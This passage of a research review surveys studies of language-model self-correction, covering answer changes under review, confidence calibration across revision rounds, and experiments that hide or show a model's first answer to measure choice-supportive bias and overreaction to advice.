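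On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, review raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 14.5 points, or 58 of 400 questions. About 55 of those were format recoveries, leaving a net gain of about three from changed answers. Chen and his co-workers tested 29 model-task pairs, using models of up to 12 billion parameters. In 12 of the pairs, at least 5% of the first answers were unreadable, and the format effects there were typically much larger than the effect of changed answers.

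The same mechanism can produce an apparent loss. An early version of their prompts used a bracketed placeholder that models sometimes copied instead of filling in, and the review prompt invited a full new derivation that often ran past the length limit. With these prompts, review appeared to lower Qwen3.5-2B's MMLU score by 5.3 points. After they repaired the prompts, review appeared to raise it by 8.0 points. The content change did not exceed 2.3 points in either case.

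The evidence does not show that unreadable answers explain the losses Huang and colleagues reported. GPT-3.5's switch from "puncture wound" to "competition" was a real change of answer, and they had added format instructions to their prompts. OpenAI has since retired that version of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the experiment and record which answers were readable.

The content change also has a weakness, because it leaves out every question with an unreadable answer, and those may be the long, difficult ones on which a model is most likely to reconsider. To check this, Chen, Qu and Wang kept the text of both rounds unchanged and forced the model to end with only an option letter or a number. Where unreadable first answers were common, this closed a median 71% of the gap between the total change and the content change. For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, the gain shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3, still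 well above the content estimate of less than one point. Either the estimate misses some real corrections or the forced ending helps the model a little.

On arithmetic and multiple-choice tasks, models with 0.8 or 2 billion parameters changed between 7% and 20% of their readable answers in five of six cases, and the changes did more harm than good overall. Models with 4 or 9 billion parameters changed at most 3% on the same tasks. The comparison includes only four models, one of each size, so something other than size could explain the difference. The larger models made modest but real gains on TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers.

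*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) also found that models overturned few of their correct answers when they reviewed their own work. On questions that the reviewing model had answered correctly and another model had not, self-review kept 467 of 468 correct answers in mathematics and 449 of 493 on knowledge questions.

### Which errors a model can repair

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports that better models were worse at repairing their own mistakes. Li gave three models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, collected the wrong answers and asked each model to verify and correct its own.

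| Model | First-answer accuracy | Errors corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 6–35% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 45 of 168 (26.8%) | 20–34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 (29.1%) | 22–37% |

Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and proposes that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's, which more often came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it. The idea is plausible, since easy mistakes are the first to go as a model improves, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, the intervals overlap widely, and a model that misunderstood a problem may not classify its own mistake reliably. The pattern also does not appear among Yang's eleven models on GSM8K, where Llama3-70B started at 90.7%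 accuracy and repaired 48.1% of its errors, while DeepSeek-7B started at 61.2% and repaired 5.6%.

Li also asked the models whether each wrong solution was correct. GPT-3.5 recognized 82% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%, yet Haiku corrected slightly more of its own. It may have solved some problems again from scratch without noticing that the first solution was wrong. Because Li showed the models only wrong solutions, we don't know how often GPT-3.5 would have rejected correct ones too. A model that rejects every solution would recognize 100% of its errors. We also don't know how often the models would have changed correct answers to wrong ones.

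The kind of task seems to matter more than the strength of the model. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested five models on finding true/false values for variables that make every clause of a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Review removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% without any right answers becoming wrong. However, the review prompt included an instruction to go through the clauses one by one, which the first prompt lacked, so a more thorough first prompt might have produced part of the gain.

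On a mixed set of 23 reasoning tasks, gains were again larger where two other models had rated the answers easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Review raised scores by 16.2 points on "who owns the zebra" logic puzzles and lowered them by 4.3 points on film recommendations.

In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced many of its answers without improving much. On 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems, it went from 22 right answers to 27 after review. It changed 17 of its original right answers to wrong ones and corrected 22 wrong ones. Because its initial accuracy was 11%, many of the first right answers were probably lucky guesses, so losing them is weak evidence that the review damaged the model's knowledge. The changes do suggest that the model was poor at telling which of its answers were reliable, and that the review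 helped little with this.

Open-ended work is harder to check than either kind of question. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write trick questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an intuitive wrong answer. The questions could not be copies or close variants of ones already in the test. Three other models judged the results, and a question failed if any judge found a fault. Each model then reflected on its failures and tried again, sometimes with an explanation of what had gone wrong and sometimes with instructions or keywords it had written for itself.

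The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but of the 567 new attempts that failed, 484 (85%) failed in the same category as before. A few kinds of failure were so common that the researchers put the rate of repeats expected by chance at 75%, so the actual rate was only about ten points higher. In one session, OpenAI's o4-mini proposed a well-known riddle about lily pads, wrongly reasoned that it was not part of the test, and offered it again on the next attempt.

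The models were told which questions they had failed and answered only those again, so this was not intrinsic self-correction. Retrying the failed questions without any reflection worked about as well as reflection in the form of instructions or keywords, so much of the improvement probably came from trying again.

### Results on frontier models

Most of these counts come from small or old models. Zhang's panel has no commercial frontier models, Li's three models are all from earlier generations, and Chen, Qu and Wang's main results cover models only up to 12 billion parameters. They also tested two much larger systems, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, and saw apparent gains of 8 to 27.5 points with a content change of zero in all five tests. But between 22% and 49% of the first answers were unreadable, so these tests are better evidence about the grading than about how such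 models revise.

The cleanest recent evidence comes from programming. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 116 medium and hard problems. Each model wrote a program, then received the problem and its program again and wrote a final version. The models could not run any code. Hidden tests scored both versions.

| Model | Passed before review | Broken by review | Repaired by review | Passed after review |
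|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | 106 (91.4%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 (71.6%) | 6 | 21 | 98 (84.5%) |

Opus 4.7 repaired 30% of its failed programs and broke under 3% of its working ones, but it had so few failures to repair that its number of working programs didn't change. GPT-5.5 broke about 7% of its working programs, yet gained 13 points because it had far more failures to repair. The prompt asked for inefficiencies as well as bugs, which may have encouraged both models to rewrite working code. Xiang and colleagues did not have GPT-5.5 solve the problems a second time from scratch, so it is unclear how much of its gain came from reading the first program.

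*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* finds that the effect on Google's Gemini models also depends on the task. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 97% to 100% on the logical formulas. On the reasoning tasks with free-form answers, it changed 1.8% of all answers from wrong to right and 0.4% from right to wrong. On the expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro abandoned 27% of its right answers and corrected 16% of its wrong ones, for a net gain of about one percentage point.

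Reasoning models also correct themselves before they give any answer, which leaves fewer errors for a separate review to find. *AhaPro* (2026) counts these changes in Chinese picture puzzles by comparing the first answer a model favours in its reasoning with the one it finally gives. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong first answers and abandoned 6 of 101 right ones. Its predecessor, Qwen 3.7 Plus, corrected 20 of 203 wrong first answers and abandoned four right ones. These figures cover only puzzles on which the model named a favoured answer early and then kept checking, so they may not be typical of its reasoning as a whole.

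## Confidence measured before and after self-revision

Studies that track a model's confidence across rounds of self-review have produced mixed results. In some, the model becomes more confident and worse calibrated. In others, its calibration error falls, or the direction of change differs between models. Much of the variation comes from what the researchers asked the models to do and how they measured confidence.

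### Rising calibration error on exam questions

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang and colleagues (not the group behind the 2023 tests) ran a loop of answer, feedback and revision on all 57 subjects of MMLU. They used two small open models, Llama-2-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length, and measured confidence from token probabilities. In some runs the models answered directly, and in others they first wrote up to 128 or 512 tokens of reasoning. Some runs used versions fine-tuned on examples of self-correction.

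With direct prompts, Llama-2's accuracy fell over the rounds, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was higher than with any other method. The reasoning model started with a much higher ECE. It stayed high in every version of the loop, even though the model's accuracy recovered from an early dip and then climbed. By the fifth round, both models' most confident answers were less reliable than in the first. ECE was lower when the models wrote out their reasoning, particularly for Llama-2. Fine-tuning helped Llama-2 but made the reasoning model worse.

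Huang and colleagues describe these results as growing overconfidence. But an overconfident model's expected calibration error (ECE) is roughly its average confidence minus its accuracy, so Llama-2's ECE could have risen just because its accuracy fell. The curves show accuracy and ECE by round but not average confidence, so they don't show whether rising confidence contributed. The reasoning model is better evidence that confidence rose, because its ECE stayed high when its later gains in accuracy should have lowered it.

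The errors are also suspiciously large. Llama-2's ECE with direct prompts stayed below 0.7, and the reasoning model's was higher than Llama-2's. An overconfident model can reach an ECE of 0.7 only if at most 30% of its answers are right, and guessing on MMLU's four-option questions gets about 25% right. Either the models were close to guessing or the program misread some of their answers or probabilities.

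### When to calibrate

Huang and colleagues then tried to correct the model's confidence with temperature scaling, which divides the scores behind its token probabilities by a number. A number above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, which lowers confidence without changing which option is most likely. A small extra network chose the number, and they applied the scaling before the first round, after every round, or once after the last.

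The paper is inconsistent about which calibration schedule worked best. Its abstract recommends calibrating in every round, but its introduction, results and conclusion favour calibrating once at the end, which gave a markedly lower ECE than either alternative. For Llama-2, the other two schedules produced a substantially higher ECE than running the loop without any calibration.

Huang and colleagues suggest that each review shifts the model's confidence, so an earlier calibration no longer fits. This explains why calibrating beforehand fails. It is less convincing for calibrating in every round, because that schedule also ends with a calibration step.

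*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) gives a clearer example of a calibration correction going out of date, although the model there trains repeatedly on its own output instead of reviewing it. Over five rounds, accuracy and AUROC barely changed (57.3% to 56.7% and 0.711 to 0.704). But with a temperature fitted only at the start, the model's average confidence ended about five points above its accuracy. The researchers could find a new temperature for each round without knowing the right answers, by restoring the average spread of the model's probabilities to its original level. Most of the change was therefore a general rise in confidence, but accuracy also fell from 86.7% to 80.0% on the fifth of questions where the model was most confident.

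### Falling uncertainty in moral self-correction

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found that calibration error fell over rounds of self-correction. They gave the open model Zephyr-7B multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a benchmark that tests for social stereotypes, and separately asked it to produce text without toxic language. In every round they repeated a general instruction, such as to keep the answer free of bias and stereotypes.

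On BBQ, uncertainty was measured from the probabilities of the answer options, and calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). On the free-text task, uncertainty was measured by how much sampled outputs differ in meaning (semantic uncertainty), and calibration by whether more uncertain outputs are also worse (rank-calibration error). Uncertainty fell on both tasks and levelled off after about ten rounds. Calibration error stabilized by the first or second round on BBQ and from the sixth round on the free-text task.

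Model size and the confidence measure explain little of the conflict with Huang and colleagues, since both groups used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and read confidence on multiple-choice questions from token probabilities. The instructions differed more. The MMLU loop gave no hint of what might be wrong, whereas the moral instruction named the fault to avoid. On many BBQ questions the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information, so telling a model not to rely on stereotypes nearly gives the answer away. Performance on BBQ rose to its best level in the first round and stayed there, and that rise alone could have lowered the ECE.

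The timing also suggests that the model was converging on an answer rather than recalibrating. Uncertainty kept falling after performance stopped improving, so the later rounds mostly increased the model's confidence in answers it was already giving. In the toxicity task, Liu and colleagues also measured how far the model's internal activations leaned towards toxic language. When they inserted an immoral instruction in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the activations immediately shifted towards toxicity, despite the earlier moral instructions. This looks more like following the latest instruction than accumulating reasons for an answer.

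Liu and colleagues left out reasoning tasks because researchers still dispute whether self-correction works on them. Their results therefore don't contradict the finding that review can worsen calibration on exam questions.

### Asking a model to criticize its own confidence

Most self-correction prompts request only a better answer. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) also had models revise their stated confidence, after reconsidering the question, their reasoning and any gaps in it. Four small models did this for five rounds and could see all the earlier rounds.

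Llama became less confident on every benchmark and Qwen became more confident. Confidence mostly stayed steady in two DeepSeek reasoning models. Averaged over the models, calibration got worse on factual questions and slightly better in mathematics, while accuracy did not notably improve. The same prompt can evidently push two models in opposite directions, so a study of one or two models is weak evidence about self-correction in general.

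In another comparison, self-critique lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a set of factual questions from 69.7% to 68.4% and raised its ECE by 4.3 points, from 0.195 to 0.238. The lost accuracy accounts for only 1.3 of those points, so confidence probably rose by about three points. On a set of yes/no questions that take several steps to answer, accuracy fell by 2.2 points and ECE rose by 1.2, so the fall in accuracy is enough to explain the worse calibration without any rise in confidence.

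### Elaboration without criticism

A model also processes its earlier answer again when a user only asks for more detail. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested whether this changes the stated confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, using 50 factual, 50 technical and 50 open-ended questions.

In the first condition, a model answered each question once. In the second, it answered and then responded to four follow-ups, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?", with the whole conversation in its context. In the third, a control, it answered the same question five times in separate conversations, to show how much confidence varies from run to run. To save money, Harshavardhan used only 15 questions per model in the multi-turn condition, five of each type.

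Harshavardhan had predicted that confidence would rise over the conversation. Claude's confidence fell by a statistically significant 3.2 percentage points between the first and fifth turns, compared with 0.4 points in the control. GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points and Gemini's by 0.1, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. Nearly all the change came from the five open-ended questions, where Claude's confidence fell by 9.4 points and GPT-5.2's rose by 2.6. Average confidence on factual questions did not change in any of the models.

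The study's calibration figures are not reliable enough to show whether these changes were for the better. The open-ended questions had no single correct answer, yet Harshavardhan scored the responses as right or wrong, and Claude's accuracy on them was near zero. A model that is almost certain of all 15 answers has an ECE of about a third if five are marked wrong, and all three models started near that value. The values then varied widely. GPT-5.2's ECE, for example, was 0.36, 0.20, 0.48, 0.06 and 0.63 over the five turns.

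The control has a more basic problem. Gemini's ECE fell from 0.327 in the first repetition to 0.005 in the second and stayed there. Harshavardhan interprets this as a natural improvement from repeated exposure, and thinks a continuing conversation prevents it. But each repetition took place in a new conversation, so Gemini had no record of seeing the question before. A difference in the scoring, or in which questions were counted, is a more likely cause.

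Claude's confidence fell regardless of the scoring. However, one follow-up asked what the model was "most and least confident about", which invites the model to express doubt. Only five questions account for most of the effect, so it is weak evidence about how Claude behaves in general.

### Whether a belief predicts its own revision

To test whether models' revisions are as unpredictable as Bayes' rule requires, He and colleagues fitted a line through pairs of earlier beliefs and subsequent changes:

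change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief + error.

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, which is zero for an ideal reasoner. A score of 0.10 means that each step of reasoning moves a belief held at 80%, on average, five points further upward than a belief held at 30%.

Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference should accept a paper. The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Telling the models to think critically barely changed the overall score (0.072, compared with 0.075 with no instruction). When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none was statistically significant.

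The prior therefore predicts a small part of each revision, and the effect may add up over many steps. But when He and colleagues used the prior to predict only whether a belief would go up or down, the results looked random.

A positive score can reflect better calibration rather than entrenchment. If a model's first estimates are too close to 50%, good reasoning should push the high ones up and the low ones down, which makes the score positive. The forecasting results give some reason to doubt that this fully explains the positive scores. Combinations with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores, and at a score of about 0.04 the forecasts were worse than always answering 50%. However, revisions moved slightly closer to the truth on average. For the paper decisions, He and colleagues could not demonstrate a link between the score and accuracy.

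GPT-4o, acting as an independent observer, provided the belief measurements by reading the models' reasoning and giving its own probability after each step. Its figures correlated well with those of two human raters (0.88 and 0.72), on about 20 problems each. But an observer has good reason to stay near 50% before seeing an argument and to move away as the conclusion becomes clear, which would itself produce a positive score. The results show that the models' written arguments tend to build in one direction, but they are weaker evidence of what probabilities the models themselves would have given.

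### Estimates before and after a task

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie Mellon University study, compared people's confidence with that of chatbots. Participants predicted before each task how many answers they would get right, then estimated afterwards how many they had got right. Nobody revised an answer or learned a score in between, so comparing the two estimates tests whether doing the task makes confidence more accurate.

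One task was to identify 20 quick sketches. Another was to answer 22 trivia questions by saying whether a number was higher or lower than a given value. The third was to answer 30 similar two-choice questions about life at an unnamed university, based on data that was not online.

| Task | Participant | Forecast | Actual score | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (of 20) | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
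| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (of 22) | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| University (of 30) | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
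| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

Gemini predicted that it would identify about half the sketches. It identified fewer than one on average, and its confidence then rose. It tended to give higher confidence to the few sketches it got right (AUROC 0.74), but its estimate of the total did not reflect how badly it had done.

The figures are more mixed than the university's own account suggests. That account, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, reports that "only the humans appeared able to adjust expectations". On the trivia, people forecast their scores accurately beforehand but afterward estimated fewer right answers than guessing would produce. The two Claude models improved, with Sonnet 3.5's average error falling from 2.15 questions to 1.44 and Haiku 3.5's from 2.50 to 2.07. On the university questions, Haiku also improved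 slightly, but Sonnet 3.7 got slightly worse.

Cash and colleagues tested these chatbots between May 2024 and March 2025, and the companies have since replaced them several times. Newer models show similar problems in programming. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten models estimate their chance of success after every action in 500 coding tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models, up to version 4.5, grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling success from failure by the end.

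In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second copy of the same model inspect the finished code for 100 harder tasks. The average estimated success rate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex (true rate 35%), 77% for Gemini 3 Pro (22%) and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5 (27%). The inspecting model was far too confident even though it could search the files, which intrinsic self-correction does not allow.

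When Kaddour and colleagues showed the second copy unfinished work, its confidence fell as the work went on. For Opus 4.5, the average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. A difference in method may explain why the Sonnet models instead grew more overconfident. Barkan and colleagues questioned the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy to look for signs of trouble. The falling estimates brought Opus 4.5's average confidence closer to its actual success rate, lowering its ECE from 0.31 to 0.21. But confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, and AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separate the two, dropped from 0.62 to 0.52, close to chance.

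### Recalibration or convergence

Telling recalibration from convergence requires looking at right and wrong answers separately. *SanSi* (2026) does this for a model that passes a question through the same layers up to eight times before answering. The model doesn't review its answer in writing, but the researchers could read its probabilities after every pass.

Over eight passes, the model's confidence rose from 76.9% to 86.9% on right answers and from 56.7% to 66.0% on wrong ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.105 to 0.082 by the third pass because accuracy was rising faster than confidence. Then the answers settled, but confidence kept rising, and ECE climbed back to 0.093. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, improved only from 0.760 to 0.795.

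The same mechanism would explain much of the disagreement over written review. Calibration error falls while a revision improves the answers by more than it raises confidence, and it rises once the answers stop improving. The moral instruction greatly improved answers in its first round, whereas Llama-2's answers on MMLU got worse. On this reading, the falling uncertainty that Liu and colleagues measured is mainly convergence, and the better calibration comes mostly from better answers. Models may also place more confidence in an answer simply because the context shows that they have already given it.

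Debates between models follow a similar pattern, although each model also sees the others' answers. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), stated confidence rose by 10.5 points when the answer was wrong and by 5.5 when it was right. Confidence in wrong answers started lower and had more room to rise, but it still finished near 90%. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that second-round confidence had a correlation of 0.69 with first-round confidence and only 0.10 with correctness.

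Kaddour and colleagues told the model inspecting the code to look for bugs instead of judging whether the code was correct. This lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell almost as much on good code as on bad, by 11 and 12 points respectively. A similar drop on both makes confidence more accurate on average, but it doesn't help anyone decide which code to distrust. A simple statistical rescaling of the original estimates reduced the ECE to 0.01.

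Opus 4.5's confidence fell by 16 points on bad code and 8 on good code, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 18 and 5. Confidence should fall more on bad code if recalibration tracks individual errors, but with only 100 tasks, the difference between bad and good code was not statistically significant for either model. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix that later failed an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, having noticed that a later function would still leave the new field out of the output.

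## Experiments that hide or show the model's first answer

When a model reviews its work, its first answer normally stays in the prompt. If its confidence then rises, it may have found support for the answer on a second look, or it may favour the answer just because the prompt shows it gave that answer before. Kumaran and colleagues separated these explanations by deleting the first answer from the prompt in half of their runs.

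### The two-turn design

In the first turn, the model answered a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of the town of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The main model was Google's Gemma 3 12B. The researchers set the wrong option 50% above or below the true latitude so that Gemma would be right about three quarters of the time. They measured the model's confidence from the token probabilities of the letters a and b, after temperature scaling on a separate set of questions.

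The second turn repeated the question and added advice from another language model, with one of six stated accuracies between 50% and 100%. The adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its answer replaced with "xx". In half of the runs, the model could also see its own first answer. In the other half, the prompt showed "xx" instead, with a note that the answer had been replaced. The model then gave its final answer. The two displays, three kinds of advice and six accuracies made 36 conditions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions once in each.

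Kumaran and colleagues tracked confidence in the option the model chose first, even if it later switched. This keeps the proposition fixed, as Bayes' rule requires. Blank advice gives no new information, so the model's average confidence in that option should not change.

A model has access only to what is in its prompt, so an experimenter can record its first answer and then delete it. Nobody could run this experiment on people, because they would remember their first answer and confidence rating. Telling a model to forget its first answer would be a poor substitute for deleting it, judging by *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026). Christian and Mazor asked two models to make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and then asked what each would have decided without knowing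 the person's race and gender. The replies were further from the decisions the models made when that information was removed than were the decisions they made with the information and no such instruction.

### Seeing the first answer

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. These averages combine all three kinds of advice, but most of the changes followed opposing advice. After opposing advice, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible.

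The comparison with blank advice is the most relevant to self-correction. Gemma never changed its first answer when the advice was blank and that answer was visible. The averages imply that it changed about 12% of hidden answers, which measures how often it gives a different answer when asked again.

Seeing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it, by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 across all the conditions. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between the model's final confidence and that of the ideal observer, which starts from the model's own initial confidence and applies Bayes' rule to the advice. A positive number means that the model was more confident than the ideal observer.

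| First answer | Advice | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Blank | 0 | −8 | −15 |
| Visible | Blank | +21 | +14 | +14 |
| Hidden | Agrees | +5 | +3 | −2 |
| Visible | Agrees | +9 | +7 | +5 |
| Hidden | Disagrees | −30 | −34 | −31 |
| Visible | Disagrees | +9 | +1 | −25 |

Kumaran and colleagues describe Gemma 3 12B as almost perfectly calibrated when its first answer was hidden and the advice was blank. They measured this calibration against an ideal observer, not against the answer key. With blank advice, the ideal observer keeps the initial confidence, so zero deviation from it means that Gemma's average confidence did not change when it was asked again. The other two models became less confident in their first choice when they answered again without seeing it. Some fall is expected if answers vary randomly, because the first choice is whichever option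 came out ahead the first time.

The 21-point rise is entrenchment, since the model had no new evidence. It almost certainly made Gemma's confidence less accurate, because showing the model its answer does not change whether the answer is right. Gemma's initial confidence was already roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09 on the separate questions.

Token probabilities depend on the preceding text, which makes them hard to compare across rounds. This design also helps with that problem, because both versions of the second prompt contain the question and the advice and differ mainly in whether the first answer is visible. Most of the gap in probabilities between the two versions should therefore come from the answer itself rather than from the extra text.

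OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, also switched answers less often when its first answer was visible (18.1% of cases) than when it was hidden (42.6%). OpenAI does not provide this model's token probabilities, so there are no confidence figures for it.

### How much the advice counted

Suppose a model is 80% confident in its first answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. If the first answer is right, the adviser will disagree 30% of the time, and if it is wrong, 70%. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should become

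0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63.

This is a drop of 0.17, and the first answer is still more likely to be right. When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would require. In this example, confidence would fall by 0.43 to 0.37, and the model would switch answers. Agreeing advice moved confidence 1.1 times as far as it should have. For opposing advice, the ratios were 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o, and the ratios for agreeing advice were again much smaller.

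The exact ratios call for some caution because Kumaran and colleagues calculated them case by case, and a ratio can become very large when the correct change is tiny. If a model is 99% confident and a 60% accurate adviser disagrees, its confidence should fall by only half a point, so a two-point fall counts as a fourfold overreaction. If the adviser is 50% accurate, the correct change is zero and the ratio is undefined. The table does not have this problem, and it also shows a large overreaction, with confidence about 30 points too low in all three models.

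The confidence levels at which Gemma switched show the same thing. With two options, an ideal observer abandons its answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. In a separate analysis of 10,000 questions per condition with the first answer hidden, Gemma was more likely than not to switch even when its confidence was much higher than the adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
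|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The top row is the most striking. Gemma usually switched to the adviser's answer even when it had been 70% confident in its own, although an adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss. Above these thresholds, the rate of switching dropped sharply, so a small difference in initial confidence could determine whether the model switched or kept its answer.

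The models gave too much weight to evidence against their first answer but hardly overreacted to agreement. One possible cause is training on human preferences, which may reward models for deferring to others, though simple deference should have made them overreact to agreement too. The pattern is the opposite of confirmation bias, which gives too much weight to evidence for one's existing view.

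### Copying or favouring its own answer

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model sticks to a visible answer simply by copying it, without rereading the question. They used a task that Gemma could do perfectly, deciding which of two numbers was even, and in some runs replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answer, so it must have been using the question.

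This rules out blind copying but not a weaker tendency to repeat whatever is in the prompt. Such a tendency would matter most when the model is unsure, and identifying which of two numbers is even is easy. Another experiment tested whether models rely more on text in the prompt than on knowledge from training. Gemma received a list of 400 invented cities with their latitudes, so everything it needed was in the prompt. It still changed its answer more often when its first answer was hidden (33.2%) than when it was visible (17.2%).

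The strongest evidence against copying came from changing the stated source of the first answer. When the prompt attributed it to another language model of similar size, Gemma changed 31.3% of hidden answers and 33.2% of visible ones, so showing the answer no longer made Gemma less likely to change it. A general tendency to repeat visible text should have had the same effect whichever model was named as the source. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on the answer being the model's own. However, the new prompt also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and that alone may have made Gemma less likely to keep its answer.

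They call the effect choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to favour an option because they chose it. Psychologists often measure that tendency by what people remember about the options, and Zhuang, Cao and colleagues adapted such a test for 17 models in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*. Each model chose between pairs of options with good and bad features, then had to match the features to the options. Most were better at matching good features to the option they had chosen than to the one they had rejected. GPT models also tended to assign bad features to the chosen option, which looks more like a general tendency to assign features to that option, whether good or bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias, and larger models generally showed less than smaller ones.

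A second test used 19 models. One copy of each model chose between two job candidates, and another copy, told of the choice, interpreted the candidates' neutral traits. Every model described the rejected candidate's traits negatively on average, while most described the chosen candidate's neutrally or favourably. The cause is unclear because the test had no condition in which the second copy was unaware of the choice. A model might interpret a candidate's traits favourably for the same reasons it chose that candidate. The experiment with hidden answers avoids this problem.

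### The same answer under another name

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, kept the answer visible but changed whether it appeared to come from the user or the model. Chat prompts label each passage with its source, so the researchers put an answer to an MMLU exam question under either the user's label or the model's, then asked for the model's confidence in it. They used six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

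They measured confidence as P(True), as a stated percentage, and on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers. Each model rated all four options in turn. The table gives averages over the six models. A base model is one not yet trained as a chat assistant.

| Measure | Extra confidence in the model's "own" answer | ECE, answer in model's turn | ECE, answer in user's message | ECE, base model |
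|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 16 points | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Seven-step scale | 27 points | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" is therefore an average, in percentage points, for the measure with the largest effect. The effect varied widely between models. On the seven-step scale, Qwen3 30B was 46 points more confident in answers that appeared in its own turn, but Llama 3.1 70B was only 2.5 points more confident. Deference to users cannot explain the pattern, since it would have made the models more confident in the user's answers.

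Since only one of the four options can be right, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the totals were between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure. When they appeared as the user's, the totals were lower but still too high, between 135% and 243%.

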